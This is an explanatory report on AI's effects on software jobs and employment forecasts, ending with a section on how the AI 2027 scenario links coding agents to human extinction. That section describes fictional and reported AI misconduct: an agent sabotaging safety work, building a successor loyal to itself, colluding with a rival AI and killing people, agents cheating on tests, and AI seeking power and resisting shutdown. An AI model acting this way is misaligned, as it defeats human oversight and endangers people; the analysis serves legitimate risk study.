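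The effect of demand is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose each developer produces *A* units of software and earns a wage *w*, so a unit costs *w*/*A* to make. If the price equals that cost, and customers buy an amount proportional to price^(−*e*), then the number of developers needed is

*L* = quantity / *A* ∝ (*w*/*A*)^(−*e*) / *A* ∝ *A*^(*e*−1)

with wages held constant. Here *e* is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. At *e* = 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%, and at *e* = 1.5 by about 1.5%.

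If productivity doubles, the price halves and employment changes by a factor of 2^(*e*−1). With *e* = 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much, but each developer makes twice as much, so the number of developers falls to 0.71 times what it was. With *e* = 1, employment stays the same. With *e* = 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much and employment rises to 1.41 times what it was. The table shows employment for three different productivity gains, two of them from the earlier example in which coding is 40% of the work.

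| Productivity gain | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 times (coding becomes ten times faster) | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 times | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3.57 times (review, testing and deployment become ten times faster too) | 0.53 | 1 | 1.89 |

In this model, better agents make the change in employment larger but never turn a gain into a loss. Only demand determines the direction.

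That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. One is that the price of software falls as far as the cost of labour. If productivity doubles but software companies pass on only half the saving, the price falls by 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.54 times as much software, and employment falls to 77% of its original level even though demand is elastic. The same happens if developers' wages are only half the cost of software and the other costs stay the same. The model also assumes that elasticity stays constant, although demand for software could eventually run out, and it treats all developers as interchangeable. Even if total employment rises, companies could replace beginners with agents and hire more senior engineers.

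The model also assumes that extra software needs extra people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for the same openings as humans at 70% of the wage. Firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but AI held about a third of the jobs by the end, and human unemployment was 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI. Banning dismissals reduced the loss of human jobs by more than half but didn't eliminate it, because AI still filled many of the new openings. A simulation can't establish how likely this is for developers, but this one shows that growing demand protects jobs only if agents can't fill the new positions by themselves.

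Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to be highly elastic and agents to be poor substitutes for engineers, so they think employment may well grow. They contrast software with farming, where machines reduced the number of workers because people can eat only so much. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and the number of American programmers has gone from almost none in 1950 to millions. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how elastic demand is, because computers also became vastly cheaper over the same period. That would have increased demand for software even if programmers had become no more productive.

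More recent evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased the number of new apps but not their total use, which suggests weak demand. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a limited amount of attention, whereas businesses have many processes left to automate. Most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry, so demand from those companies probably matters more than demand for phone apps.

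New jobs may also take longer to appear than old ones take to disappear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues this from decades of US census records on existing and new firms. The "Canaries" data can't test it because they follow a fixed set of established firms, so they miss developers hired by companies founded since 2021.

### Two forecasts for 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) puts growth for all jobs at 3.5%. For developers alone, the bureau expects about 17,470 extra jobs a year, according to WageDex, which republishes the bureau's figures. The previous projection was 267,700 extra jobs between 2024 and 2034, or 26,770 a year, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in July. The bureau has therefore cut the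 growth it expects by about a third.

There will be many more openings than new jobs. WageDex estimates about 95,300 openings a year, 82% of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. Young developers could therefore find work even in a shrinking occupation, if companies replace the people who leave and are willing to hire beginners for those jobs.

Unlike the bureau, forecasters on Metaculus expect the number of software developers to fall. In the site's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, they forecast that American employment in the most AI-exposed occupations will fall by 17.2% by 2035, with software developers among those with the largest decreases. Metaculus's summary gives no separate figure for developers. If their number also fell by 17.2%, there would be about a quarter fewer of them in 2035 than if it grew by 10%.

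Some Metaculus forecasters think the losses will arrive more slowly than AI's abilities suggest. Patrick Molgaard cites people who processed photographic film, whose numbers took from 2010 to 2015 to halve even though digital cameras had made their work effectively obsolete. The example supports his point about delay, but that decline was also far faster than any the Metaculus forecasters expect for exposed occupations, so it also shows how quickly jobs can disappear once a decline starts.

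Official job counts should eventually show whether Metaculus's forecast or the bureau's was closer, but job titles could make those counts misleading. If lawyers and accountants build their own software with agents, the statistics will still count them as lawyers and accountants. If companies start calling their engineers "builders", as Boris Cherny has suggested, the official count of software developers could fall without anyone losing a job.

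## What do economists and forecasting panels expect for employment as a whole?

Most economists and forecasting panels expect AI to have a much smaller effect on employment than the best-known forecast of mass unemployment suggests, although they are far less sure of this if they assume rapid AI progress. Dario Amodei made that forecast in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

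### The boldest claims

The figures in Amodei's forecast are Axios' paraphrase. In his own words, he described a possible world in which the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Since he was describing a possibility, the forecast can't strictly be proved wrong, but it has numbers and a final deadline of May 2030.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs wouldn't necessarily raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In November 2026 the US labour force was 170.5 million people, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Unemployment of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work. White-collar workers hold about 62% of jobs, or roughly 101 million. For the loss of half the entry-level ones to put 10 million people out of work, a fifth of all white-collar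 jobs would have to be entry-level, and nobody who lost one could find other work or stop looking. Unemployment of 20% would mean 27 million more people out of work, so the losses would have to spread well beyond entry-level jobs.

Amodei has since moved back and forth, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In May he argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. In June he suggested that significant and lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends government responses to three possible levels of unemployment (about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level) and acknowledges that confident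 forecasting is difficult.

Other company leaders have made similar claims. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Automating tasks does not necessarily eliminate jobs, and software developers have kept theirs while handing over much of their coding to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", but did not say how many or when.

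Nikola Jurkovic, an AI researcher, forecast in November 2026 that most current jobs would be gone within ten years. That could happen without mass unemployment if people moved into new kinds of work. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did jobs that had not existed in 1940. But that change took nearly 80 years, far longer than the ten in Jurkovic's forecast.

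In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. The table combines figures from The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) and Rzeczpospolita's *Wiadomo kto zapłaci za rewolucję AI. Anthropic opublikował szokujące prognozy*. The 62% above also comes from the Rzeczpospolita article.

| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does | GDP compared with no AI | White-collar unemployment | Workers' share of income |
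|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.5% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Almost a third | +32.4% | 17.9% | 45.2% |

Overall unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, near the bottom of Amodei's range. To reach that figure, the researchers had to assume that AI improves itself and takes over almost half of all white-collar work. Workers' share of income falls from about 60% to 45.2%, but the economy is 32.4% larger, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (1.324 × 45.2 = 59.8). White-collar wages, however, are 11.5% lower than without AI.

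### Unemployment so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Garicano writes in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that a rate of 4.1% is half a point higher than when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999.

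The low rate partly reflects a shrinking workforce. Unemployment fell in November because 178,000 people left the labour force, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) cites retirements and the government's immigration crackdown as reasons for the smaller workforce. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one fell by 547,000, according to IBTimes UK. It should have risen if people were giving up because AI had taken the available work.

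Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude than among other workers. He also did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027 and Amodei's in May 2030, so both could be right, although Lichtenberg presents McCrory's view as a rebuttal of Amodei.

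Some economists expect AI to slow hiring soon. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics forecast that job growth would fall to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, because interest rates would be higher and companies would use AI for work that people had done. The average for 2026 so far is 70,000, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even 50,000 would probably keep unemployment from rising, since economists think the United States now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population.

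### What the Chicago Fed study asked

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports detailed forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations) and 38 superforecasters, and 401 members of the public also completed the survey. The survey took eight hours on average and experts were paid $100 an hour, so the answers are more considered than those in most surveys.

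However, only about 3% of the invited experts (147 of 4,866) finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and location, but this changed the results little. They couldn't correct for views about AI, which may have influenced who was willing to spend a working day on the questions.

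The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much as LEAP had. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

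An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as humans are today. But the scenarios described what AI could do, and according to the instructions, regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. Everyone then forecast the economy, first taking into account all their uncertainty about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn.

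### Small changes expected, large ones possible

The labour-force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when people give up looking, whereas the unemployment rate leaves those people out. The table shows each group's median forecasts for around 2050, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Group | Annual GDP growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
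|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 58.3% by 2050. Most of the fall has little to do with AI. Even with slow AI progress, they expect participation to drop to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. Their overall forecast is only 0.9 points lower, a difference of about 2.4 million people at today's population.

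Rapid progress would leave labour force participation 4.2 percentage points lower than in the slow scenario. In a population of about 270 million adults, that means 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

Economists expect unemployment of 5% in both 2030 and 2050, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. AI specialists expect 8% in 2050 under rapid progress. These forecasts look far milder than Amodei's partly because unemployment excludes people who aren't looking for work. If progress is rapid, economists expect 6% unemployment and 59.3% participation in 2030, which would leave 55.7% of adults with jobs (0.593 × 0.94). Unemployment of 10% at November 2026's participation rate of 61.8% would leave nearly the same share, 55.6% (0.618 × 0.9).

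If AI progresses rapidly, the economists therefore expect about as few people to be working in 2030 as in the mildest version of Amodei's forecast, although they expect more of those without jobs to have left the labour force. This comparison is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions. Amodei's upper figure of 20% unemployment would leave only 49% of adults in work.

Economists are also very unsure how rapid AI progress would affect labor force participation. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges into one distribution. If progress is rapid, that distribution gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Since economists give rapid progress a 14% chance, this scenario adds about two percentage points to the overall chance of such a drop.

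Labor force participation is falling slightly faster than economists forecast. They expected a rate of 61.0% at the start of 2030, but if the decline since January 2025 continues at the same pace, the rate will be about 60.4% by then, roughly halfway between their forecasts for the slow scenario (61.5%) and the rapid one (59.3%). But retirements and lower immigration could lower the rate as much, so a low rate in 2030 would be weak evidence of an effect from AI.

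### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread. If *Y* is the outcome, such as growth, and *S* is the AI scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

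The first term is the spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The second comes from differences between the scenarios' average outcomes. Each term can be split further into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55% with rapid AI progress and 59% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall expectations are 58.6% and 57%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. If they give rapid progress the same chance but expect different participation rates when it happens, they disagree about the economy.

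| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy, given the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the economy is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about AI in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, and roughly 200 times as large in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement among them.

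These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, although economists disagree widely about which of the two is more likely. A quarter of them give slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Moving the 43 percentage points between those figures from slow to moderate progress raises expected growth in 2030 by about a quarter of a percentage point. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts spans one percentage point, so the main result should still hold for 2030.

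This result is less secure for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but don't specify how it develops over the next 20 years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different AI systems in 2050, but the calculation counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about the economy. The researchers also acknowledge that the sample may be missing people who expect the most extreme progress.

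A comparison with LEAP supports this conclusion. In February 2026, LEAP's participants considered rapid progress more likely than the Chicago Fed sample had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### Two other panels

LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The economists in the Chicago Fed study expect 10%, up from an estimated 3% in 2024. They expect only 24% even if AI progresses so rapidly that it can outperform people at most tasks in 2030.

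Metaculus forecasters expect total employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the site uses for comparison is growth of about 3%. At today's employment level, the difference is about 9.8 million jobs, which is close to the loss by 2050 that economists associate with rapid AI progress.

The forecasters also expect the average working week to shrink from 38 hours to 34. Combined with the fall in employment, this means about 13% fewer hours worked. Some think the official figures will understate the change, because people may keep their jobs but do less work. The forecasters expect unemployment among young graduates to double from 6% to 12%, while wages rise. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters, expects an 11% fall in employment once people who have stopped looking for work are included.

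### Why mass unemployment might not happen

Economists in the Chicago Fed study most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth despite better AI. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. But factory owners had to redesign their factories to get the most out of electric motors, while an office worker can start using AI on an existing computer. Programmers adopted coding agents within about two years. Hospitals, banks and courts will probably take longer because they have to satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

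A second argument is that automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued in May 2026 that greater efficiency can increase demand, and that the slowest step, which may still need a person, limits how much the whole process can speed up. New tasks can also appear, as they did for most of the workers in Autor's estimate. Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so new work may arrive too late for people who lose their current work.

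A simple model shows why speed matters. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

With the job-finding rate *f* at 25% and the job-loss rate *s* at 1.04%, unemployment is 4%. Doubling *s* or halving *f* raises it to 7.7%, and doing both raises it to 14.3%, in the middle of Amodei's range. AI could therefore cause mass unemployment without eliminating most jobs, if people lost jobs twice as fast and took twice as long to find new ones. So far people aren't losing jobs twice as fast. New claims for unemployment benefits fell in late November 2026 to their lowest level in more than 57 years. Finding work is harder for young people, whom The Straits Times describes as virtually locked out of the labour market.

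### When machines do everything more cheaply

Economists often reply to fears of mass unemployment with the theory of comparative advantage, which implies that people can have useful work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or prepare 20 tax returns in an hour, while a person can write five reports or prepare four returns. In the time it takes to prepare one return, the AI could write five reports, but the person could write only one and a quarter. If there isn't enough AI to do everything, the AI should therefore write reports and people should prepare the returns.

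The theory doesn't say what people will earn. Suppose companies can rent as much AI as they like for $10 an hour. A tax return then costs 50 cents, so a person who prepares four an hour can't charge more than $2. Writing reports would pay 50 cents an hour. In general, the most a person can earn in competition with AI is

*w* = *c* × (*h*/*a*)

where *c* is the hourly cost of AI, and *h* and *a* are what a person and the AI produce in an hour, for the task where people compare best. If a shortage of chips kept the price of AI at $100 an hour, the person could still earn $20. As AI gets cheaper or more productive, the limit falls, and nothing in the theory keeps it above what a person needs to live on.

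People who refuse to work for $2 an hour and stop looking for a job don't count as unemployed. In this extreme case, the unemployment rate could stay low while labor force participation collapsed. Amodei's forecast of high unemployment would then be wrong, even though AI had taken most of the work.

The limit doesn't apply where customers insist on a human. Metaculus forecasters expect the number of schoolteachers to grow, partly because of what parents want from a classroom. Whether jobs like these could employ most people depends on how much customers will pay for a human and who has the money. If most income goes to the owners of AI, everyone else may have little to spend on human teachers, carers or performers.

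If AI progress is rapid, economists in the Chicago Fed study expect workers' share of income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050. But they also expect the typical household's income, after inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000, compared with about $92,000 if progress is slow. They assume that people will still have work worth paying for, or that governments will share out enough of the gains.

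## How does the argument run from coding agents to human extinction?

The best-known argument connecting coding agents with human extinction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's agents automate coding in March 2027 and outperform every human at AI research by September. The story then splits into two endings in October. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI that it has reason to distrust, and a successor of that AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

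Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project. Their team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then worked out how the same situation could end better. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, and they thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that a vague forecast is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but he thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when each is unlikely. Errors in the details therefore don't refute the argument, which fails only if one of the main steps doesn't lead to the next.

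### What happens in the story

The table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
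| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the research; the best humans still add judgement | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

About half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power. If algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

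Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where OpenBrain can check it. As a result, Agent-4 pursues research and influence and treats the company's rules as obstacles. Researchers notice signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gains the trust of politicians and generals, who let it run weapons programmes and build robot factories. In 2029 it agrees with its Chinese counterpart to create a joint successor, and humans mistake the deal for a peace treaty. By 2030 the factories need the land that people live on, and the successor releases biological weapons.

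### When might agents automate coding?

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a slightly more demanding milestone was 2030. By January 2026 the group had moved its dates later, to late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, mainly because it concluded that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario assumed.

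The dates have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year.

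In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and introduced a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. It starts from *u*, the number of times faster that engineers at AI companies code with AI, and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. Kokotajlo expects an automated coder when *u* reaches 20. The wait in months is then

*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are *u* = 2 and *d* = 5, which give a date of May 2028, 21 months after August 2026. The table varies both. For *u*, 1.2 is the highest speed-up in METR's second trial, and 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. For *d*, the doubling time of 3.6 months comes from the growth in such self-reports.

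| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | June 2027 | September 2027 |

None of these dates is absurdly early or late, but they all assume that the speed-up keeps growing exponentially until it reaches 20. The self-reports are also weak evidence, as METR's first trial showed.

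The group was somewhat reassured that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But its members chose the inputs themselves, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Forecasters also disagreed from the beginning about when superhuman coders would arrive: FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the scenario, had expected them to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

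As the August update made clear, these forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the update, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He set both figures below the model's output, which he thought was too confident.

### From writing code to doing research

An automated coder is not yet an automated researcher. METR uses a simple formula to show how much research speeds up if AI helps only with code. If researchers spend a share β of their time coding, and AI lets them produce *M* times as much code, their research output rises by a factor of

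*U* = *M*^β

If coding takes up half of research time, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic gives at most √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Research also speeds up far less than coding in the scenario. The Agent-3 workforce is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast.

To go further, AI would have to take over the rest of research, including deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. Some evidence suggests that this is starting to happen. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research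 decisions than humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research taste.

But those preliminary results cover only tasks whose answers researchers can check, and models did badly in November when METR had them design new tests of AI. AI may therefore be learning to choose well between experiments before it can think of good ones.

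### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that feedback alone doesn't imply runaway growth. An AI can get better at many tasks without getting better at the ones that limit the pace of research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition is

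(return to research) × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

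Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, or about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

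At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of a little over 2%. A loop below the threshold can therefore double the speed of progress without running away, and METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with such a loop.

The 9% is an average over 16 points, but AI's usefulness has probably not grown evenly. If the whole fourfold speed-up had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true speed-up is twofold, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, the same assumption gives only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, which makes their calculation better evidence about the past two years than about the next two. As evidence of the rise, they cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing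 power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Limited computing power is the most serious obstacle. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and many of the best algorithms pay off only in very large models, so a company that discovered one couldn't make full use of it without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also think agents may quickly find the easy improvements and then face diminishing returns. And agents may get better only at work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics. AI research would then accelerate by its own measures while other abilities improved slowly.

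The scenario accounts for the shortage of computing power but assumes that a large AI workforce can overcome much of it. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, and algorithms improve 50 times as fast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time it takes to train a new system that uses better algorithms, which made very fast acceleration less likely.

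### How quickly could AI change the rest of the world?

Even if AI research accelerated this much, people would still have to put the results to use outside the laboratory. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this takes decades wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason for the slow adoption. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

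They also argue that some knowledge comes only from slow experience. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them crash as often as a chess program loses. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and societies probably won't allow much more of that just because AI could use the results. This argument doesn't depend on how fast AI research goes, so it directly challenges the last three years of the scenario.

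The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without their employers' involvement, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. The scenario also requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how poorly current AI learns from limited data. Future systems may learn from experience as efficiently as people, or more so.

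The reply is convincing about AI companies, but less so about governments and armies. The scenario requires generals to let an AI run weapons programmes within about a year of its creation, whereas a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. In the scenario, factories also produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, though the AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry presents more barriers than office work. Politics could also cause delays. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

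Slow adoption would not by itself prevent the catastrophe. If the robot factories took 20 years to build instead of two, people would have far more time, but they would still have to discover that the AI was working against them and act.

### Why would an AI want power?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the last part of the argument into three claims: some AI systems develop goals that differ from human ones, some of those systems seek power, and they permanently disempower humanity. Any of these claims could be false even if those before it were true, because an AI with the wrong goals may have no reason to seek power, and one that seeks power may not get it.

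The argument that an AI could end up with the wrong goals starts from the fact that developers reward behaviour that looks good instead of writing goals into the AI directly. A system that fools the evaluator earns the same reward as one that does the job. Agents already exploit this by cheating on tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Halstead suggests in the August update that such problems have made coding agents less useful, and that developers may have to fix them before anyone gets an automated coder.

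But cheating on a test is very different from a lasting plan against humanity. An agent that deletes a failing test may have learned only that passing earns a reward, and may not cheat elsewhere. *AI 2027* acknowledges great uncertainty about what goals advanced systems would have. Its scenario also assumes that by 2027 AI systems no longer reason in readable text. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first systems to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, people will notice bad intentions much more easily and the outlook will be better.

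In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) gives the standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Money, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them whatever its final goal. He adds that a capable AI might actively resist people's attempts to stop it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

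Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep such systems under control without first giving them the right goals. Companies can audit an AI, monitor what it does and give it access only to what it needs, much as they already protect their computer networks. The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures work while AI is close to human ability, and in the slowdown ending a mediocre control system helps save humanity by giving people more time. It doubts the measures would work against an AI much more intelligent than the people who designed them. In August the group judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure even against today's agents.

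An AI that took control would not necessarily kill anyone. In the race ending, the AI keeps people rich and comfortable for several years, then kills them because they are in the way of further growth. An AI with a little concern for people might instead leave them alive but without power, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

### How such an argument becomes a number

Carlsmith used a similar argument to estimate the probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six claims about AI systems that make plans, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the probability of each claim on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

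| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
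| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

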